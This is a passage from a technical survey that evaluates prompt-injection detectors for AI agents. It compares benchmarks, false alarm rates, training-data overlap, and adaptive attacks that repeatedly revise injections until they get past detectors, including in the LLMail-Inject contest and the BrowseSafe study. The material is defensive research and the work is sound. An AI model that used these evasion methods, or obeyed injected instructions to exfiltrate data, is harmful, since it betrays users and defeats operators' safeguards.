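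The required F1 also excludes settings that some operators might accept. A detector with no false alarms would still have to catch 90.5% of attacks to reach 0.95. With a different threshold, DistilBERT could lower its FPR on the whole stress set to 5% while catching 78.9% of attacks, and an operator with other defences might choose that trade. This result is optimistic because Shire and Kim chose the threshold using the stress set's own labels. To find the right threshold, an operator would need labelled look-alikes from their own traffic.

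### Training on harmless look-alikes

Shire and Kim also retrained their two neural detectors with 419 extra harmless prompts that contained security-related language. On the written prompts, DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, and DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2%. On the public prompts, DeBERTa's FPR barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, though that drop could be due to chance variation between training runs. F1 stayed the same on the ordinary test but dropped slightly on medical, legal, financial and programming text.

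The extra examples resembled the written prompts much more than they resembled the public ones. PIGuard's remedy has the same problem, because similar methods produced its training texts and its test. Using anywhere from 100 to 419 extra examples made no clear difference on the public prompts, so adding more of the same kind is unlikely to help.

Training a detector on harmless examples from the same source as the text it will check might reduce false alarms. Shire and Kim did not test this, but their results hint at it. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations that was absent from its training data. It flagged 18% of the prompts from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly, and its harmless training examples had included paraphrases of other prompts from both collections. Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because the collections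 also differ in content and only 68 prompts came from Dolly. It would fit the PromptShield results, though, where a model trained on chat raised far fewer false alarms on chat.

An operator could apply this by collecting harmless texts that the detector flags, labelling them and training on some of them. The operator would have to keep the rest out of training to test whether the new detector improved.

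### Giving the detector more context

A detector that sees only the text often can't tell whether an instruction in it is legitimate. A request to translate a paragraph is normal in a translation tool and suspicious in a spam filter. The detector in *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) compares the text with the application's job. A language model summarises the developer's instructions and the incoming prompt as tasks of two to five words, such as "send email". The model then decides whether each incoming task is related to the application's job, and the detector flags the prompt if any task is unrelated.

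One study compared eight existing defences on a new benchmark with three levels of difficulty. The easy level uses known attack techniques, the medium level adds new ones, and the hard level mixes several tasks in one prompt. DataSentinel, a detector trained against simulated attackers, made no errors at the easy level. At the medium level, its false positive rate (FPR) was 40% and its false negative rate (FNR) was 55%. At the hard level, it flagged every harmless prompt and still missed 28% of attacks. SecAlign had an FPR of 50% and an FNR of 60% at the medium level, which rose to 60% and 70% at the hard level. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to look for injections, did best at the hard level, with an FPR of 12% and an FNR of 35%.

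A method called Known-Answer checks whether a model still follows a planted test instruction after reading the suspicious text. At the medium level, it had no false alarms but missed every attack. Its false positive rate (FPR) of zero therefore doesn't show that it works, since a detector that never flags anything would get the same result.

The remaining four defences were prompt templates, which add warnings, markers or repeated instructions around the incoming text. At the medium level they had an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 88% to 99%, which is strange because reversing every verdict would produce an almost perfect detector. A template doesn't issue verdicts itself, so the result may reflect how the researchers decided what counted as a flag. DataSentinel's FNRs are also hard to reconcile, because its rate for the whole benchmark, 67%, is higher than its rate at any of the three levels.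 The exact rates in these results therefore deserve little weight.

PromptSleuth itself had an FPR of 14.5% and an FNR of 0.1% on this benchmark with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Many of the false alarms came from summarisation requests where the user's document contained task-like passages. With GPT-5 mini, both error rates were below 0.1%. On AgentDojo, an independent benchmark for assistants that use tools, the GPT-5 mini version had an FPR of 2.4% and an FNR of 3.4%. This version took 13.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 seconds for a trivial request to the same model.

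These results suggest that context can reduce both kinds of error, but the near-perfect score comes from a benchmark that suits the method. Wang and colleagues define an injection as an unauthorised task, and their detector flags tasks that don't belong. However, some attacks use actions the application routinely performs. In the email contest, attackers wanted the assistant to send an email, which is part of its job. A two-word summary such as "send email" would make the attack look related to that job. To catch it, a detector would need to check whether the user had asked to send that message to that address.

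## Do benchmark scores predict how a detector behaves in an agent?

A team choosing a detector for an email assistant usually starts from published benchmark scores, but the text in a benchmark may look quite different from the text the detector has to screen. The assistant is an agent, an application in which the model picks tools, reads what they return and decides on the next step, so its detector has to screen search results, calendar entries and confirmation messages.

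### Three public test sets

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a test set that places 250 attack instructions at the beginning, middle or end of emails, news articles, tables and programming questions. A model answers a question about the text or summarises it, and an automatic check tests whether the output carries out the attacker's instruction. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, describes the inserted sentences as plain commands. In the BIPIA study, GPT-4 still followed 31% of them, and the 25 models tested followed 12% on average.

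*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with attacks placed in tool outputs. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacks to get 1,054 cases. Each case starts as if the agent had already made the right first tool call. The agent then receives a scripted output containing the attack, and the test records what it does next. For 32 of the 62 attacks to succeed, the agent must fetch private data and then email it to the attacker. The attacks succeeded in 24% of all cases against an agent built on GPT-4, excluding runs with unusable output. In the data-theft cases, the agent fetched the data 33% of the time, and once it had the data, it sent it 98% of the time.

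*AgentDojo* (2024) comes closest to a working application. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat, with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. The agent makes its own tool calls over several steps. Code then checks the simulated environment for results such as a sent email or a money transfer (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Researchers can add their own attacks, but the included ones are relatively simple.

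BIPIA measures a model's answer, InjecAgent measures an agent's next step or two, and AgentDojo measures a complete run. None of them was designed to score a detector. Testers who use them this way extract the benchmark's texts, run the detector on them, and find harmless texts for comparison. The choice of harmless texts can determine the result.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), Liu tested 15 detectors and two judge models on text that an agent's tools return. Liu first collected tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo stores the sequence of tool calls that solves each of its 97 tasks, and Liu ran these calls without a language model in an environment that contained no attacks. This produced 339 outputs.

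To get injected outputs, Liu put an attack in every place where AgentDojo allows one and ran the same calls again. Any output that differed from its counterpart in the clean run contained an injection, and the rest were harmless. A live model might have made different calls the second time, which would have made the comparison unreliable.

Liu first tried the seemingly simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack text. But AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output with one of the attacks as harmless. Correct detections of those attacks would have been counted as false alarms.

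Liu repeated the procedure with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. τ-bench has no built-in places to insert attacks, so Liu appended InjecAgent's instructions to product names, since a marketplace seller could plausibly write those. A third set used BIPIA's emails, tables and programming answers, with attacks only from BIPIA's test half.

The stored sequences used for replay lack the mistaken calls a live agent makes and the error messages it receives. No agent read the outputs, so the study measures how a detector classifies agent text but can't show whether a missed attack would have worked.

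### Detection scores on three test sets

The table shows seven of the detectors and both judges. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold on AgentDojo's harmless outputs, and a task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. The other columns give recall at 1% FPR, with the threshold set separately on each test set.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
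|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PIGuard** | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| **ProtectAI v2** | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| **Prompt Guard 2 86M** | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| **Prismor** | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| **Sheltron** | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| **Wolf Defender** | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| **Horizon-Labs** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
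| **Qwen2.5-7B as a judge** | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B as a judge** | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but ranked thirteenth of 15 on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73% of AgentDojo's attacks, but it gave some harmless outputs equally high scores, including the maximum score for a message that only confirmed a password change. Raising the threshold enough to let such messages through also let through almost every attack.

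Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of detector pairs ranked in the same order on both test sets minus the number ranked in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, tau was 0.01, so the BIPIA ranking was no better than chance at predicting which of two detectors would do better on AgentDojo. Tau was 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, so in both cases about two-thirds of the detector pairs kept their order. None of the three values differed significantly from zero. With only 15 detectors, a moderate relationship can't be ruled out, but a team couldn't rely on there being one.

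Small differences in the AgentDojo column mean little. Liu lists 585 harmless outputs, but the counts imply only 195 distinct outputs, each counted three times, once per attack. A threshold that flags 1% of them depends on the one or two with the highest scores, so the Llama judge's recall of 55.3% has a 95% interval from 27% to 75%. The upper limit of PIGuard's interval is 4.4%, so the small sample does not explain its sharp drop in recall.

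Liu describes all the recall figures as upper bounds because the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts to the detector would get more attacks past it.

### False alarms carry over better

Tau between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67 for the share of harmless outputs flagged, so roughly five out of six pairs of detectors kept their order. This agreement is more convincing because the two benchmarks have different authors, tools and data formats. The rates were less stable than the ranking. Prismor's rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, while the first Prompt Guard's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%.

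Ordinary text was a poor guide. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. An operator who tested it on emails alone would expect few problems and then find that it stopped most tasks. (Strictly, "stopped" is an assumption here. Some applications might drop the flagged output and finish the task without it.)

Some false positives come from how the text is formatted or labeled. AgentDojo returns records in which each value follows a field name, such as "message". When Liu removed the field names from the outputs of the attack runs, PIGuard's false positive rate (FPR) fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labeling the text a tool result instead of "other" cut its FPR on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

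These changes take an operator almost no effort, but they didn't turn a weak detector into a good one. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at 1% FPR. Sheltron's recall on AgentDojo at the same FPR fell from 30.3% to 20.1% with the more specific label.

### What the detectors had seen in training

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for copies of the test sets. The data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half and 31% of its harmless emails. It contained no attacks from the test half, so PIGuard had not memorised the attacks behind its score of 95.1%. But the same designers created the attacks in both halves and inserted them into the same kinds of text. Adding the training half to the test raised PIGuard's recall only to 97.9%.

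In November 2025, Mozilla.ai tested ten detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and concluded from BIPIA's emails and tables that PIGuard was a strong guardrail against indirect injection. The harmless half of the test came from another collection of prompts, which contained no emails, tables or tool outputs. Even on these, the published precision and recall imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter. Given Liu's results, the test shows only that PIGuard detects BIPIA's attacks in the kind of text PIGuard was trained on.

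PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu placed the attacks in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing new ones. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar context, although only nine attacks were new and they may have been easier to detect.

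Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. The best evidence is Horizon-Labs, which led on both agent benchmarks. Its training data includes five public collections of injections planted in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found no attacks from the test sets in those collections. Other results fit the conclusion less well. Sheltron was also trained on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, although its description mentions no such training.

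Only two of the 15 detectors had training data open enough to audit, and the search could detect only exact copies. Wolf Defender's scores need particular caution because its developers evaluated it on a benchmark made from AgentDojo's attacks and haven't published the detector's training data.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Liu worked with finished detectors and could only infer the effect of their training, whereas Fomin (2026) controlled the training in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, gathered 105,000 texts from 18 datasets; 47% of the texts were malicious. The data include BIPIA, InjecAgent and emails from the LLMail-Inject contest, but also jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests, so the results concern more than injection. The detectors were simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations.

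Detectors are usually tested by cross-validation, which shuffles all the texts together, trains on four-fifths of them and tests on the remaining fifth, rotating until every text has been tested. The training and test texts therefore come from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, again in rotation. The AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 with Llama-3.1-8B, and by 8.0 to 16.5 points with three other models.

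Leaving a dataset out of training reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On a collection of real, harmless emails from the company Enron, accuracy was 99.2% when the training data included other Enron emails and 82.6% when it included none. Since every email was harmless, this means the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, though the two figures come from different samples. On a dataset called SafeGuard, accuracy barely changed. Results also varied unpredictably with the model whose activations the detector read. With InjecAgent left out of training, the detector caught 98.9% of its attacks using Llama-3.1-8B and none using Qwen-3.5-2B.

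Fomin suspects that detectors partly learn to recognise the dataset. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless text, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets, such as an email's layout, also reveals the label. A second classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. But a gap remained in datasets that mix attacks with harmless text, and removing 14 features that looked like such shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. None of seven standard remedies closed it.

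The drop in AUC may be somewhat exaggerated, because the lower figure pools scores from 17 classifiers with different training data, and a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in each. But the losses on single datasets, which don't depend on pooling, were as large as 25 points.

### Attack goals that most detectors missed

All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent act, for example by sending money. BIPIA's attacks have more varied goals, and Liu used them to see what each detector missed at a 1% false positive rate. The attacks that were hardest to detect told the model to drop the user's request and do an unrelated task, such as a translation. PIGuard caught 93% of these and the first Prompt Guard caught 39%. No other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

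Other weaknesses differed between detectors. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that altered the answer to the user's own question, for instance by having the model write it backwards, but only 16% of those that planted code to change the user's system. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the answer-altering attacks and 61% of the code-planting ones. A high AgentDojo score can't show such gaps. How much they matter depends on the application, since an attack that only makes the model translate its answer is a nuisance but leaks no data.

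The judge's results also depend on its instructions. Liu asked the judge whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested, and told it to ignore ordinary requests between people. Fomin tried four prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, and recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, while the FPR ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. The prompt with the highest recall flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which would make it useless for the email assistant.

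### Long documents

Most of these test texts are short, but an email thread with attachments can run to thousands of words. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu) tested detectors on academic papers, CVs, code changes and email threads of up to tens of thousands of tokens. For each type, it used 100 generated documents as well as real ones. The attack was a passage that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a conference committee demanding a high rating for a paper.

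The table gives the range across the four types of generated document.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| **DistilBERT** | 100% | 0% |
| **Known-Answer** | 100% | 0% |
| **DataSentinel** | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| **Prompt Guard 2** | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| **Attention Tracker** | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| **Prompt Guard, first version** | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| **PIShield** | 0% | 13–85% |
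| **DeBERTa (ProtectAI)** | 0% | 100% |

DistilBERT and Known-Answer flagged every document, and the ProtectAI detector flagged none, so none of the three distinguished attacks from harmless documents. Results were similar on the real documents. On Enron email threads, Prompt Guard 2 flagged every harmless thread, and the first Prompt Guard missed every attack.

Known-Answer failed in the opposite way at the medium level of the PromptSleuth tests, where it flagged nothing. A very long document may distract the model from the planted test instruction even when there is no attack, which would explain the reversal.

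Length is probably not the only cause of these failures. The DistilBERT detector seems to be Fmops, which the other Liu study excluded because it flagged even some plain sentences about things like the weather. Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rate is harder to explain. In that same study, it flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of ordinary short passages, depending on the version. If its errors were independent, a paper of 20 such passages would trigger a false alarm 2% to 6% of the time, far below the 75% that Liu and colleagues measured on papers. The two studies may have set the detector up differently.

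Liu and colleagues also cut the documents into segments and flagged a document if any segment looked suspicious. Smaller segments reduced misses but increased false alarms, and no segment size gave acceptable rates of both.

The study isolated the effect of length more cleanly with MetaSecAlign 8B, a model fine-tuned to resist injections. Attacks never succeeded when the model saw only a paper's abstract, but they succeeded 2% of the time when it saw two more sections and 78% of the time when it saw the full paper. However, the 78% figure matches an average over all four document types reported elsewhere in the study, where the rate for papers alone is 100%. The success rate therefore rose with length, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

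Attacks that a detector misses can still succeed against newer models. With no defence, the same kind of attack succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-5.6, averaged over the four document types. The model gave the result the attacker wanted 8% of the time when there was no attack.

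## How well do detectors hold when the tester adapts?

The recall figures in the last section come from static tests, in which the attacks don't change in response to the detector. PIDS-Bench is also static, and Shire and Kim state that their attacker gets no feedback from the detector and never adapts its inputs. In an adaptive test, the tester knows or probes the defence and revises each attack until it works or the budget runs out.

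### What makes a test adaptive

Adaptive tests differ in what the tester knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between testers who can read everything inside the model, those who see only its output scores, and those who see only its final output. A tester may also know how a defence works without having access to its internals. For example, the organisers of the LLMail-Inject email contest explained their defences to participants and linked to the papers behind them, but kept the assistant's system prompt and the exact name of the email-sending tool secret.

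How well a tester can adapt also depends on the feedback available. With a detector's score, the tester can tell whether a rewrite came closer to passing, while a verdict shows only whether it passed. The final outcome may not even reveal whether the detector or the model stopped the attack. *PIArena* (2026) treats detected attacks and ignored ones as separate kinds of failure and gives the attacking model different guidance for each.

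Two studies measured how much feedback helps attackers against whole agents. In *CoER* (2026), a trained attacking model with at most three injections per case succeeded in about 39% of 1,187 cases with full feedback and in 30% with none. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) is normally told only the total number of cases in which an attack succeeded. When it received separate results for each user task, its success rate in AgentDojo's travel service rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

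The budget is usually a number of attempts. *AutoDojo*'s overall success rate rose from 26.0% with two rounds of revision to 30.8% with twelve, but attacks on the bank and the team chat stopped improving after six rounds. A larger budget made more difference in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). The most robust model in that study, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

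The attacker can be a program or a person. Most programs repeatedly propose a text, try it, score the result and build on the best attempts, but some do this much better than others. In the same swarm study, a ready-made attack program broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own program broke 6 within 25 queries. A defence may therefore survive an automated test only because the attack program was weak.

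Most tests stop a scenario at the first successful attack and report the attack success rate as the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. This rate can only rise as more attempts are allowed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that this measure counts a success on the first query the same as one on the last, and proposes a score that discounts successes by the number of extra queries they took. Contests often instead report the share of all submissions that worked, which is usually far lower because it includes every failed attempt.

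### Why testers assume a strong attacker

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power, a convention that Nasr and colleagues trace to an 1883 treatise on military cryptography. Under this assumption, a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the limits of one attacker. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. They consider a defence insecure if a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors is enough to break it.

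One successful attack proves that a bypass exists, but failed attacks are evidence of a strong defence only to the extent that the tester tried hard. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers learned this when variants of known attacks repeatedly broke newly published defences. Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluations of language models have ignored this lesson, because many reuse old lists of attack prompts and others run a general attack program without adapting it to the defence.

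*AutoPI* (2026) recommends testing against a well-resourced attacker and stating how many attempts the attacker was allowed for every figure reported. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a written protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions. The protocol gives the attacker full knowledge of the policy and sets out what success or failure would mean.

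### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Two address jailbreaks, and the rest mainly address prompt injection. The researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked every success by hand.

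Defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt failed almost completely against the adaptive attack. It succeeded over 95% of the time against two of them, while AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist attacks, did no better, with the success rate rising from 2% to 96%. MELON, which compares two runs of the same agent, allowed 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew its design.

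Four of the 12 were detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's commercial service Model Armor. The researchers tested them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A language model revised each attack for up to 800 queries, using the detector's confidence score and verdict and the agent's behaviour. In the table, the agent's model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last column, where it is GPT-5 mini. "Tasks completed" refers to AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks, and the median covers only scenarios where the attack eventually worked.

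| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to success | Tasks completed | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| **Prompt Guard** | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| **ProtectAI** | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| **Model Armor** | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| **PIGuard** | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

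Three of the four detectors let through 90% or more of the adaptive attacks on the Gemini agent. It is fairer to compare these rates with the undefended agent's, which was 100%. Prompt Guard lowered the success rate by six percentage points with Gemini and not at all with GPT-5 mini. The researchers left out some attacks for ProtectAI because the detector had mistaken the secret those attacks were meant to steal for an attack and removed it. ProtectAI's 81% is therefore weak evidence that a detector can make matters worse.

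PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks best, but it also almost halved the share of completed tasks. Liu similarly found that PIGuard, at its default threshold, would stop about 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detector would remain as resistant if an operator tuned it to an acceptable FPR, and Liu's figures support this doubt. With the threshold set for an FPR of 1%, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker would have little to overcome.

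Results from a fixed attack can be misleading. GPT-5 mini resisted AgentDojo's standard attack every time, with or without a detector, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios when there was no detector.

### People and automated search

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that was placed in a tool's output and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read the text. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

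The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted a scenario and the search had only one run at it. Three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in about 75%, close to the search's rate, and the search did better than the other two. Much of the crowd's advantage therefore probably came from its size.

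The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% with Prompt Guard. A detector is unlikely to help attackers that much, so participants may have reused texts that had already worked or put more effort into one version of the challenge. The listed rate is 0.0% for two GPT-5 settings with ProtectAI. If people beat every challenge, as claimed, those settings must have had a few successes that rounded down to zero.

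Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons. Small static tests can mislead, and defences with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Automated attacks are useful, but surviving them is necessary rather than sufficient for robustness. Human testers still find attacks that programs miss, so developers should make their defences easy for outsiders to try. Finally, models that grade attacks are unreliable, because an attacking program may learn to score well with the grader without achieving the goal.

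The researchers caution that their figures are not comparable across defences, because they used each developer's own test and different kinds of attack. The four detectors did face the same scenarios and search, but each percentage is based on only about 80 scenarios, so a gap of a few points between two detectors is too small to show that one is better.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

The main phase of Microsoft's email contest drew 371,000 submissions from 292 teams between December 2024 and February 2025. A second phase in March and April 2025 drew 90,916 submissions from 110 more teams.

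The main phase had 40 sub-levels, each of which combined one of four email tasks, one of two models (Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini) and one of five defences. Three of the defences were detectors: Microsoft's text classifier, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's activations for signs that an email has changed the model's task. The fourth, spotlighting, marked the emails as outside text and told the model not to follow instructions in them. The fifth combined the other four.

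Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply. After each submission they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had flagged it, whether the assistant had called the tool, and whether the address and content were right. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare defences by the share of teams trying a sub-level that solved it, because success per submission would depend too much on where teams chose to experiment. The first column of the table below covers the task that required stealing a profit figure from GPT-4o-mini's mailbox. The second averages over all four tasks. The last two give recall on emails that made the assistant call the sending tool, when the researchers replayed them after the contest.

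| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success | Recall, main phase | Recall, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text classifier, first version** | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| **Spotlighting** | 52.9% | – | – | – |
| **TaskTracker with Phi-3** | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| **Language model as judge** | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| **All together** | 16.6% | – | – | – |

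The judge missed only 0.6% of attack emails in the replay, yet nearly a third of the teams that tried got past it and stole the figure. This is partly because teams kept trying, and partly because the replay includes emails written to get past other defences, which the judge may catch easily. Measuring recall on stored attacks, even ones written by adaptive attackers, cannot replace letting attackers work on the detector itself.

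Successful teams did need more submissions against the judge, on average almost six times as many as against the classifier. These averages leave out teams that gave up. The counts also varied enormously among successful teams, so a typical one may have needed far fewer than the average.

To strengthen the defences for the second phase, the organisers updated the classifier and the judge's instructions, based TaskTracker on newer models, and blocked emails that resembled attacks from the main phase. No submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. This is the best result for layered detection in any of these tests, and it seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues' report that their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails.

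The model behind the detectors probably explains some of the difference. For one task in the second phase, a leaderboard lists three successful solutions against all the defences with Phi-3 behind them, and none with GPT-4o-mini. Attackers could therefore beat the combined defences when the model behind them was easier to manipulate. The second phase was also shorter and offered only the two simpler email tasks. The organisers changed so much at once that they can't tell which change helped.

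Stacking also raised false alarms. On 1,000 real Enron emails, the classifier flagged none, the two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the judge flagged 5.0%, although it had flagged no synthetic emails. Together they flagged 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that too high for a deployed assistant without further calibration.

The second-phase emails were harder for the text classifier to detect but easier for TaskTracker (last two columns of the table). This may be because an attack that looks more like ordinary mail can still change the model's internal state. The contest did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, it supports using detectors that read different signals.

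### The same web attacks, unchanged and revised

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on the same cases. Researchers from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities collected 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well by recognising the topic or layout. About 32,000 of the injections come from live websites that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

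The static half of the study tested general models as judges, along with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector trained on part of the collection. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general models (91.6) but flagged 14.3% of clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 of 98.3 and flagged 1.4% of clean pages. On the same pages in Markdown, its F1 fell to 93.3 and it flagged 7.4% of clean pages.

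BrowseSafe-Adapt, the adaptive half, starts with the original injection. If the attack fails, a language model reviews what the agent did and another revises the injection, for up to 64 attempts. A separate check, fixed in advance, decides whether the attacker's goal was met. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded between 0.5% and 4.0% of the time, depending on the agent. After revision, the rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for five other agents.

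Many of these attacks only changed the agent's answer. Goals that required changing something in the application, such as its files or messages, were achieved less often, at 8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5. An operator concerned about data theft should look at those figures separately.

Chen and colleagues then placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and repeated the search. The detector read each page as Markdown and substituted a notice for any page it flagged.

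| | Original injection succeeds | Success within 8 attempts | Success within 64 attempts | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No detector** | 4.0% | 78.9% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| **BrowseSafe-Guard** | 1.4% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. But on 82.8% of the tasks, the attacker found a text within 64 attempts that passed the detector and achieved the attack's goal. A few more attacks succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, for example by disrupting the user's task. When the attacker's goal was to change the application, the detector lowered the success rate from 82.1% to 66.7%.

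The detector had trained on injections from the same collection, so 94.5% may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar ones. Most of the original injections failed even without a detector, so the detector isn't the main reason for their low success rate. The researchers first ran them without adapting them to the agent, and a static replay can't show what an attacker would have tried next.

Users may not notice a successful attack, because the agent usually still completes their task. It did so in 182 of the 194 cases where an attack changed the application despite the detector.

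### How strong should the test attacker be?

Some checks withstand even a strong attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds against nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application's code, which checked replies before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The testers had planted the secrets, and looking for known secrets is a much narrower task than recognising any possible injection.

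Operators may object that few real attackers are like those in these tests. Many attacks are crude, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic ones. The best evidence is that BrowseSafe-Guard detected 94.5% of a set of injections found mostly on live websites. But Chen and colleagues found candidate pages with an existing classifier and a list of suspicious patterns, then kept only those that other models recognised as injections. Attacks that evaded these checks are missing from the set, so the true rate could be lower. The benefit also depends on the product. Against AgentDojo's standard attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the success rate from 30% to 0%, while Model Armor cut it only to 28%.

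A real attacker may also have only a few tries, but this helps the defender much less after the first one. In Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the attacker's first turn counted. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, the success rate reached 60% within eight attempts. An attacker who sends email can easily make eight attempts, and could spread them over eight employees of the same company.

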